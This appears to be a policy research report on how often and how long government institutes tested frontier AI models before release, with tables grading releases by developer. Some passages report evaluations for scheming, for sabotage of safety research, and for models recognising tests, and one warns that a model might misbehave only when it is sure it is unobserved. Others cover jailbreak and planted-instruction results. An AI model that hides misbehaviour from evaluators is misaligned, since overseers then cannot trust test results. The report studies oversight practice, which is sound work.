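OpenAI's confirmed share was lower than Anthropic's in 2024 and 2025 and equal to it in 2026, at 25%. Part of the earlier difference comes from what each company released. In 2025, half of OpenAI's releases did not advance its frontier, while all five of Anthropic's did. By the narrow count, the gap that year shrinks to one model, with OpenAI at 67% and Anthropic at 80%.

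The yearly shares depend on how individual models are counted. Treating early access to o1-preview as a test would double the confirmed share for 2024 to 67%. Counting GPT-6.1 Terra as a mid-size model launched on its own would lower the 2026 share to 2 of 9 (22%). If the "reported" tests of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.5 were confirmed, the 2026 share would double to 50%, and the narrow share would reach 80%.

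The UK institute ran both confirmed tests of OpenAI models in 2026, in September and November. The last confirmed test of an Anthropic model that year was in July. Whatever kept the institute from testing Fable 5.1, it could still test new American models that autumn.

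## Surveys and model reports from Google, xAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

Anthropic and OpenAI often name the government institutes that test their models. Google and xAI usually mention outside testers without naming them, so a reader can't tell whether a government was involved.

These companies, together with Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, have 28 releases in the wide count. Only four are graded below, and none has a confirmed test. "Not checked" means the developer's release document was not examined for this count. That document may well name a government tester.

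| Release | Year | Public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | outsiders believed the UK institute had tested it | Not checked |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro update, 2.0 Pro | 2024–25 | – | Not checked |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | unnamed "third party external testers" | No public evidence |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2025 | early access for the UK institute | Reported |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | – | Not checked |
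| Gemini 4 Argon | 2026 | early access for the US government, no agency named | Reported |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 4 Neon | 2026 | – | Not checked |
| Grok-2, Grok 3 | 2024–25 | – | Not checked |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | unnamed testers, according to a survey | Not checked |
| Grok 4.20 | 2026 | unnamed "third-party evaluators" | No public evidence |
| Grok 4.3, 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 | 2026 | – | Not checked |
| Llama 3, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 | 2024 | – | Not checked |
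| Llama 4 | 2025 | no outside testers mentioned, according to a survey | Not checked |
| Muse Spark, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 | 2026 | – | Not checked |
| Microsoft MAI-Thinking-1 | 2026 | – | Not checked |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 2024 | – | Not checked |

Amazon's Ergo came out in December 2026, after the count for these companies stops, except for Google's.

### Google's reports

Google made its broadest statement about government testing in December 2025, when Isaac and Larter (2025) wrote in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind had worked with the institute since November 2023 "to test our most capable models". Read literally, this would cover most of Google's five releases in 2024 and 2025, since four of them were more capable than anything it had released before. But Isaac and Larter didn't name any models or say whether the tests came before release.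 In its safety framework, Google DeepMind promises to involve external parties only "where required or appropriate", so the framework doesn't show which models were tested or when either.

The general statement isn't evidence that a particular model was tested, as the case of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows. Google released the model in spring 2025 without the short safety document it calls a model card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the model had undergone "pre-release testing", but specified only "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations". According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google did not answer the magazine's direct questions about the UK institute. The model card Google published on 16 April didn't mention outside testing. On 28 April, Google added a reference to external testers but didn't identify them.

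Google explained in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, that it publishes a detailed technical report once per model family, and that the next would follow when the 2.5 series became generally available. Readers therefore had very little information at the time of release about whether any government had tested the model.

Google was quicker with Gemini 3 Pro, publishing its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) in November, the month the model launched. Google concluded that the model had not reached any of the company's "critical capability levels", the points at which Google thinks a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. The model did cross a lower warning threshold for hacking. It solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set but none of the 13 in a newer set.

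Google wrote that "specialist independent groups" had tested the model with methods they chose themselves. In chemistry and biology, they found that it might save trained people time but was of little use to less trained people and sometimes hindered them. In a separate test on radiological and nuclear risks, the evaluators rated its potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four levels. Google uses the phrase "third party evaluator(s)" for both tests, so it isn't clear how many groups took part.

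The groups tested an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro. Google argued that this made no material difference, because its own evaluations showed no significant change in capability between that version and the final one. This is a reasonable way to save time, and the UK institute has considered doing the same, but it relies on Google's tests to show that the outside tests apply to the final version.

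Google named one outside group in the document, Panoplia Laboratories, which ran a randomised trial of whether language models help novices with practical laboratory work. However, the Gemini model in that trial was the older 2.5 Pro. In December, Isaac and Larter also named three private organisations, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode, as testers of models including Gemini 3.

The UK institute had access to Gemini 3 before release, so it probably tested the model. This is the same kind of evidence as for OpenAI's o1-preview, so Gemini 3 Pro gets the same grade, "reported". The general statement about testing Google's most capable models somewhat strengthens the case for Gemini 3 Pro.

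Google limited Gemini 4 Argon to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts when it announced the model on 30 September 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, the company said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access before making the model widely available, but it didn't name an agency. Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and consumers 13 days after the announcement.

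If Argon's release date is 13 October, the government clearly had access before release. But the wide count uses 30 September, when the first outside customers got the model, and Google's announcement doesn't establish that any government work had started by then. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has sections on independent external testing for weapons-related risks, hacking and manipulation. Their headings don't name the testers, so the grade is based on the announcement.

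*Google debuts flagship Gemini 4 Carbon model with cybersecurity upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) describes early access for organisations such as internet providers, which use the model to fix flaws in their own systems. Google also reported that Carbon blocked every attack in a Gray Swan benchmark, apparently the one that both government institutes helped create. As with Fable 5.1, that result doesn't count as a government test.

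### xAI's card for Grok 4.20

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is dated 7 April, by which time the public could already use the model. xAI had given an early version to unnamed evaluators, who tested which requests it refuses, with a focus on catastrophic risks, and looked for deception and scheming. xAI did not disclose how long they had or what they found. All the scores in the eight-page card come from xAI's own tests, mostly on the final version.

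Some of those scores would have been worth checking by a government tester. With safeguards off, Grok 4.20 correctly answered 54% of questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, compared with a human baseline of 22%. It also solved 53% of a set of hacking challenges, up from 43% for Grok 4. xAI judged that the model's hacking ability did not substantially increase the risk of cyber-attacks because other companies' models were at least as good.

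These were public benchmarks, and the biology and chemistry tests were largely multiple-choice. They resemble the part of the UK institute's first tier that takes the least work to run. xAI did not describe any trial of its own comparing how people did on a task with and without the model's help.

In another xAI test, the instructions a business gives the model encouraged misuse. Grok 4.20 complied 32% of the time, twice Grok 4's rate. xAI attributed the increase to the newer model being better at following a business's instructions.

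xAI also wrote in the card that the model did worse than the human baseline on multi-step genetic cloning problems, but the card's table shows the model ahead, 67% to 60%. This small error understates an ability that matters for biological risk. An outside tester with a right to comment on the draft might have caught it.

### The Future of Life Institute's comparison

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared outside testing at eight developers, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. It based the comparison on the European Union's code of practice for AI, which asks signatories to let qualified independent evaluators assess their models for severe risks. The code exempts models already shown to be comparably safe, and companies that can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The evaluators don't have to be governments, so a company could do well in the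 comparison using only private firms.

| Developer | Model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest access before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK institute, Apollo Research | early version | not given |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | UK institute, CAISI, seven private groups | no safety training or filters | 2 to 3 weeks |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | unnamed | filters switched off | 3 to 5 weeks |
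| xAI | Grok 4 | unnamed | no safety training or filters | more than 5 weeks |
| Meta | Llama 4 | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| DeepSeek | R1 | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 | a Chinese state academy | no safety training or filters | not given |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | not mentioned | not mentioned | not mentioned |

Google and xAI say they gave at least one tester more time than OpenAI gave any of its testers. xAI also said that outside testing finished before its staff used Grok 4 widely, and that it released the same version that went through the final round of safety tests. If these answers are accurate, xAI's testers had better conditions than the testers in many of the government tests that count as confirmed. But xAI has not named a tester, so nobody outside the company can ask one whether the answers are accurate.

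In its answers, Google described access to a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled "Preview 05-06", apparently for 6 May 2025, but the public had already been able to use an earlier version for more than a month. Google may have meant that the testing came before general availability, which would still be too late for a count that treats the first public version as the release.

Google also told the Future of Life Institute that its testers included civil society and commercial organisations, and that it paid them for their time. After the testers handed over their data, Google's own experts rated the severity of the harms and wrote the reports. These testers sound like private contractors, since a government institute would presumably not take money from a company it was examining, but this doesn't rule out a separate government test.

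Meta's entry for Llama 4 is "Not Mentioned". The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testers, and so no information on which version they might have used, how long they had it or whether they could publish their findings. The omission matters more because Llama 4 is an open-weight model.

Three of the eight developers (38%) named a state body, but that isn't an estimate of the share of releases tested, because the indicator covers only one model per developer. The choice of model matters a lot. Only two of OpenAI's six releases in 2025 had a confirmed test, and OpenAI qualifies because the indicator covers one of them, GPT-5. If the comparison had used GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.1, OpenAI would probably have had no government tester to name.

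### Why unnamed testers don't count

A phrase like "third-party evaluators" can mean a government institute or a private company. The four unnamed organisations that attacked GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, for example, were all private. Counting every unnamed tester as a possible government body would add many private tests to the total.

Naming a tester also lets other people check the developer's account. When Gemini 3 came out, Mowshowitz complained that Google had not named its outside testers. He hoped they included the government institutes but found nothing to verify it, and argued that known testers could at least confirm the basic facts. The UK institute did this for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 by writing that it had tested a pre-release version. The AI Agent Index, a database of AI agents hosted at MIT, had the same problem with the Gemini app, for which Google mentioned outside raters but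 did not name them.

Google and xAI may have good reasons for withholding testers' names, such as a tester's request for confidentiality. The UK AI Security Institute said in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 therefore count as "no public evidence" rather than "known untested".

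### Did the agreements of May 2026 lead to named tests?

In May 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements that allow CAISI to test their models before release. These and the renegotiated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI brought the number of participating companies to five, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Meta and Amazon were not among the five, although both had taken part in the testing session at Bletchley.

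An agreement of this kind allows testing but doesn't show that a test happened. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements also cover assessments after release and related research, so CAISI could be working with a company without having seen its next model.

The best evidence that the May agreement had a result is the early access to Argon, almost five months later. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that Google was taking part in the US government's "voluntary pre-release process". Washington set up that process after briefly forcing Anthropic to suspend access to its Mythos and Fable models in June. The early access to Argon may therefore have come from this process rather than the May agreement, and the agency involved may not have been CAISI.

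Whether governments tested xAI's and Microsoft's models before release remains unresolved. Grok 4.20 was already public when xAI signed its agreement, and xAI's later models and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 were not checked for this report. Microsoft appears in the Future of Life Institute's comparison as a tester, because its red team examined GPT-5 for OpenAI.

### The confirmed share by company

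| Developer | Releases in wide count | Confirmed | Reported | No public evidence | Not checked | Confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 0 of 3 graded |
| xAI | 8 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 of 1 graded |
| Meta | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | unknown |
| Microsoft | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | unknown |
| Amazon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | unknown |

The zeros are minimums because 24 of the 28 releases have not been checked. Counting early access to Gemini 3 Pro as a test would raise Google's minimum to 1 of 9 releases (11%), and also counting early access to Argon would raise it to 2 of 9 (22%).

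All four graded models were more capable than anything their developer had released before. Anthropic and OpenAI have confirmed tests for 13 of their 24 such releases. Four models are too few for a firm comparison, but the selection of minor releases can't explain why Google and xAI have no confirmed tests. For Google, at least, much of the difference probably comes from what it discloses, since it has said that it gave a government early access for two of its three graded models.

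## Open-weight models and models from outside the United States

The wide count includes 37 releases from four Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai) and the French company Mistral. Another five are Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download. Only one of these 42 releases has even a reported government test. The other 41 make up just over half of the 77 releases with neither a confirmed nor a reported test.

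| Year | All releases | Chinese | Mistral | Share from outside the US | Share with Llama added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 21 | 4 | 3 | 33% | 52% |
| 2025 | 29 | 11 | 1 | 41% | 45% |
| 2026 | 52 | 16 | 2 | 35% | 35% |
| Total | 102 | 31 | 6 | 36% | 41% |

The share from outside the US is probably too low for 2024 and 2026 because the release lists have gaps. For example, the count leaves out Kimi K3.1 Pro. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (People's Daily, 2026) reports that Moonshot released the model's full weights in November.

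### Why the institutes test these models late

No Chinese developer joined the Bletchley testing session or the CAISI agreements, so the British and American institutes usually get access to Chinese models at public release.

A late test of a closed model can still lead to a fix, as it did for ChatGPT agent, but fixing a model is much harder once its weights are open. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) explains that the developer of an open model can't monitor private copies, improve their safeguards, withdraw them or ban users. Users can also easily undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.

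Some Chinese developers offer a model through their own service before they publish the weights. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), which mentions no government tester. A test during such a gap comes too late to count as pre-release in this report, but the developer could still act on the results before publishing the weights.

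### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. That may be why CAISI still published two such reports in July 2026, after officials had halted its public reports.

| Model | Released | Report published | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 125 days |
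| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 to 2 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | about a month at most |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | 31 days |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |

R1-0528 and V3.1 are outside the wide count, so these reports cover five of its 31 Chinese releases.

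For the first report, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely to follow instructions an attacker had planted as agents built on the American models.

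The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented these results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI's later reports were less one-sided. CAISI called Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though it solved only 40% of one set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. Its answers to politically sensitive questions matched about 26% of the Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

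CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of them not public, and combined the results with a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ). The function σ converts the difference into a probability, which is one half when ability equals difficulty. CAISI chose the values that best fit all the results and converted them to a scale on which a 400-point difference means ten times the odds of success. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 had about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tasks both could solve, V4 Pro cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks.

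CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the model as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused when working as an agent on ten tasks that involved turning known flaws into working attacks. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

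UK AISI and CAISI's report on Kimi K3 was the quickest and the narrowest. They ran only a few hacking tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. In the simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The report came out four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. Moonshot then released them, according to TechInformed.

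### What a late test can still achieve

An independent test can correct a developer's claims. DeepSeek reported that V4 Pro performed as well as models about two months old, while CAISI found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had fixed its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 Pro did badly. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had kept private.

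Defenders can also use late tests to estimate how long they have to prepare. The UK institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months before them, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Both were also cheaper to use than Opus 4.6. One attempt at a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, though V4 Pro made less progress in each.

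In some ways, open weights make a tester's job easier. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from a public website and ran it on its own servers, so it needed no permission from Z.ai and knew it was testing a model the public was using. It could also have removed the model's refusals, as a determined criminal would, but it chose not to. Its safeguard results therefore measure only how easily someone can misuse the model through prompts.

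Testers can reach very different conclusions about the same safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. It refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests. The wording probably explains the difference, since the model also refused none of CAISI's agent tasks, which didn't state a malicious purpose. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in November that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss.

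The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). CAISI and the UK institute needed seven days to run a few hacking tests on Kimi K3, so a 72-hour assessment would probably consist of little more than automated questions.

### Does a Chinese state academy count?

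Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology on evaluations of "general safety issues". The academy is a state body under China's industry ministry, so a test it ran before release would count here, as a British or American government test would.

The survey answer doesn't establish that such a test took place. Z.ai said that outside evaluations of hacking, scheming and the model's awareness of its situation were finished before its own staff used the model widely. It didn't say whether the academy ran those evaluations or when the "general safety" work took place. That work may also have covered different dangers. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) notes that Chinese companies must follow content-safety rules, some of them about politics. A check for forbidden political statements wouldn't test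 whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

GLM-4.6, the model in the survey, is therefore graded "reported". Under Z.ai's stated terms, outside evaluators could run unlimited queries and, after release, publish without the company's approval.

Chinese oversight may become more important to this count. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought Beijing might soon change its rules as models such as GLM-5.2 caught up with the frontier.

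### Grades for the five developers

"Not checked" again refers to the developer's release document.

| Release | Public evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | no outside testers mentioned, according to a survey | Not checked |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | both institutes tested the published weights | Known untested |
| DeepSeek, other 5 | – | Not checked |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Max | no outside testers mentioned, according to a survey | Not checked |
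| Alibaba, other 11 | – | Not checked |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | CAISI report 36 days after release | Not checked |
| Kimi K3 | institutes tested the hosted version; UK institute waited for public weights to do more | Known untested |
| Moonshot, other 4 | – | Not checked |
| GLM-4.6 | evaluations by a Chinese state academy, timing unclear | Reported |
| GLM-5.2 | both institutes tested the published weights | Known untested |
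| GLM-5.3 | two-week delay for Z.ai's own safety work | Not checked |
| Z.ai, other 3 | – | Not checked |
| Mistral, all 6 | company took part in the Bletchley testing session | Not checked |

"Known untested" here means untested by the British and American institutes. A Chinese body may have examined any of these three models, and Z.ai's survey answer makes that quite possible for GLM-5.2. The lower bound for the group is 0 of 37, and the upper bound is 34 of 37 (92%), or 100% if a Chinese test can't be ruled out. The British and American institutes probably tested none or almost none of the Chinese models before release. Mistral is harder to judge because it had at least agreed in principle to work with governments.

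### The open-weight exclusion of August 2026

On 4 August 2026, White House officials briefed AI companies on a voluntary framework for testing models before release. It covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) confirmed with three people familiar with the policy that open models are exempt. The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so its terms are known mainly from unnamed sources.

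The exemption covers open models from Nvidia and any successors to Meta's Llama or OpenAI's gpt-oss. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) also reported that Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, might not have to submit even their closed models for review, because these may not count as state of the art. Chinese open models are exempt too, according to The Standard's *White House spares Chinese developed open weight AI models*, which relays a Bloomberg report.

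The exemption probably makes little difference for Chinese models, because the framework depends on developers' cooperation. An adviser at a lobbying firm told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). The dispute is mostly about whether American open models should be tested.

Supporters of the exemption argue that a safety review achieves little if anyone can later remove the safeguards, a reason Tech Brew also suggests for the decision. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) adds that putting open and closed models through the same process would create paperwork without protecting people equally. On the commercial side, national cyber director Sean Cairncross wants American open models to become the world's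 first choice, ahead of cheap Chinese ones. In an industry letter published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories wrote that open models spread the benefits of AI and give Americans more control over the technology they use.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory government tests of both open and closed models, according to Guancha's *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026). SmarterX's *Washington Is Close to Vetting AI Models Before Release* notes that he has denied that Anthropic ever wanted open models banned. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, objected that a voluntary scheme for closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a handful of companies, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). Both camps have commercial interests. Anthropic sells closed models that compete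 with free ones, and Nvidia, which signed the letter, makes open models and sells the chips they run on.

Removable safeguards are a good reason not to spend weeks testing an open model's refusals, but they don't justify skipping tests of what the model can do. If those tests found a dangerous ability, the developer could still keep the weights private or give defenders time to prepare. Neither option is available after release. Testing before release is arguably more useful for an open model than for a closed one, because nobody can recall an open model.

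The exemption may not last. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials are considering adding open models later, and Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that exempt models might face review if their capabilities jump. But without a test before release, the government would probably learn of such a jump from the developer's own results or from testing the model after its weights were public.

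## How long testers had

A three-day government test counts as much towards the confirmed share as one that lasted months. The UK institute began attacking GPT-5's safeguards in May 2025, more than two months before OpenAI launched the model. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days.

### Three ways to measure a window

The time a tester had can mean the days from first access to launch, the days spent testing, or the days with the final version of the model. The first is the easiest to calculate because it needs only two dates, but it overstates the time available for testing, because testers need some of those days to set up and write up their results, and the developer needs some to respond.

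METR, a private evaluator, got its first checkpoint of GPT-5, for example, on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August. METR therefore got access four weeks before launch but tested for about three weeks. These dates come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which lists published testing periods up to April 2026. It is unclear whether METR still had access on launch day, or how long it had the version that customers got.

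Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the research for the list, and miclchen made spot checks and corrections. The list's figures for the UK institute match Anthropic's system cards.

### Published windows for government testers

| Model | Tester | First access to launch | Testing | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK institute | 7 days | length not given | snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK institute | at least 11 days | 8 days | early snapshot |
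| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | not given | one-week window, at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK institute | not given | 3 working days | early snapshot, findings later confirmed for the final model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | not given | one-week window | not given |

According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the UK institute got access to the model on Monday 22 September 2025. Anthropic released it the following Monday and included the institute's findings in the card, so the institute had at most five full working days to test the model and write up the results. Anthropic acknowledged that this was "fairly short notice", and the institute called its work a preliminary exploration.

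Anthropic reported in the Opus 4.5 model card that testing began on 13 November and lasted eight days. It isn't clear whether these were calendar days or working days. Eight calendar days would have included six working days, while eight working days would have lasted until launch day. CAISI's red-teaming covered biology and assessed whether the model could suggest accurate laboratory protocols and come up with new ideas for biological threats.

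The institute spent all three of its working days with Opus 4.6 testing alignment, mainly whether the model would sabotage AI safety research. It later confirmed to Anthropic that its findings seemed to hold for the final model, so it must have had some time with that version too. CAISI's one-week window comes from miclchen's list, which quotes the card. The card's contents page lists two sections on CAISI's work, one on biology and one on hacking.

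CAISI therefore tested both Opus models, as did the UK institute listed in the table of Anthropic's releases. This does not change the number of confirmed tests, because each release counts once.

A third government body, the National Nuclear Security Administration, has no published testing period. Part of the US Department of Energy, it has partnered with Anthropic since February 2024 to evaluate the company's models for nuclear and radiological risks. To protect nuclear secrets, it gives Anthropic only high-level results, which Anthropic doesn't publish.

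The evidence on some later models is less precise but also suggests that testers had little time. The UK institute had the launch version of Fable 5 for its safeguards tests, which is rare, but had not finished them when Anthropic released the model. It ran out of time to test GPT-6 Astra on tasks in which the model takes actions. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the institute had no time to test Mythos 5.1 before release.

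### Private testers' windows

Private evaluators have published more dates than governments have. Everything in this table comes from miclchen's list, and none of the testers is a government body.

| Model | Private tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | about a week |
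| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | three weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | under 12 days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The two figures for o3 come from OpenAI's card and METR's report. They agree if OpenAI meant working days, since 15 working days is three weeks.

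METR's longest windows were two to three times as long as any government window in the first table. The difference between the two tables may have more to do with the developer than with the kind of tester, because all the long windows were for OpenAI models and all the government ones were for Anthropic models. Anthropic seems to have given everyone about a week. METR did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, and outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 also had one week.

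Apollo's test of Opus 4.6 is the clearest case of one that failed for lack of time. Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and Anthropic launched the model on 5 February. Apollo found no severe misalignment in its preliminary tests, but the model's outputs often included statements that it was being tested. Apollo thought that learning much more would require substantial new experiments, which would take too long to develop. It therefore gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic published a statement that the work should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

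### The European standard of 20 business days

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate testing period for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a separate standard for outside evaluations, uses the same figure for substantially new systems.

None of the published government testing windows comes close to the European period of 20 business days. The three working days on Opus 4.6 are 15% of that period, and a week is 25%. The UK institute's eight days on Opus 4.5 are 30% if they were calendar days and 40% if they were working days. METR's three weeks with GPT-5 are 75%. However, METR had exactly 20 business days between first access and launch, so a company could appear to meet the standard by choosing the more generous measure.

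A short government test doesn't by itself breach the code. The code's wording covers "most" risks and methods, which allows exceptions, and a company could give a government three days but a private evaluator a month.

A full 20 business days, or 28 calendar days, is also longer than the median gap between Anthropic's releases in 2026, which was 24 days. Testers could still keep up by starting earlier and overlapping their tests, but they could not test the models one at a time.

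Some releases probably need less testing time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) suggests that basic access might be enough for a minor update, and recommends deeper access for models with large jumps in capability. But Opus 4.6 was more capable than any model Anthropic had released before, so it was a poor candidate for the shortest test on the list.

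### What more time buys

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less mostly have to rely on what they already have, such as public benchmarks, simple prompts and known methods of attack. These can reveal obvious weaknesses. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, build better tools for it to use, repair tests that didn't work and repeat the ones that did. They are then less likely to miss a dangerous ability (a false negative) or to overstate one.

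New tests matter more as models approach perfect scores on the old ones. Opus 4.6 solved about 100% of a public set of hacking challenges when given 30 attempts at each, and Anthropic concluded that it could no longer use its existing benchmarks to track progress in hacking. A tester with three days to run similar challenges will learn that the model can solve them, but not how much harder a challenge it could solve.

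Repeated runs matter most for detecting rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So a hundred clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3%, and ruling out rates above 0.3% takes about a thousand. The UK institute found no sabotage by Opus 4.6 but warned that the model might do it extremely rarely, or only when confident of not being caught. More runs help only with the first possibility.

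The second requires scenarios that the model can't distinguish from real work, and those take time to build. When the institute showed Opus 4.6 a single conversation from a test, the model recognised it as a test 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. For Opus 4.5, the institute had built software that produced more realistic scenarios than the standard tool. It would have had little chance to improve their realism further in three days.

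Studies with people take even longer. In Anthropic's trial with Opus 4.5, experts had four days to plan the reconstruction of a virus, either with the model's help or with only the internet. Even without the time needed to recruit participants and grade their work, the trial was longer than the UK institute's entire test of Opus 4.6. The length of the trial also affected the result. In an earlier trial with a two-day limit, participants without a model scored lower than those who had four days, so Anthropic compared participants who used a model only with the control group from the same trial.

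Three working days is also shorter than the one to two weeks that the UK institute's procedure allows for the first round of automated tests, including the write-up.

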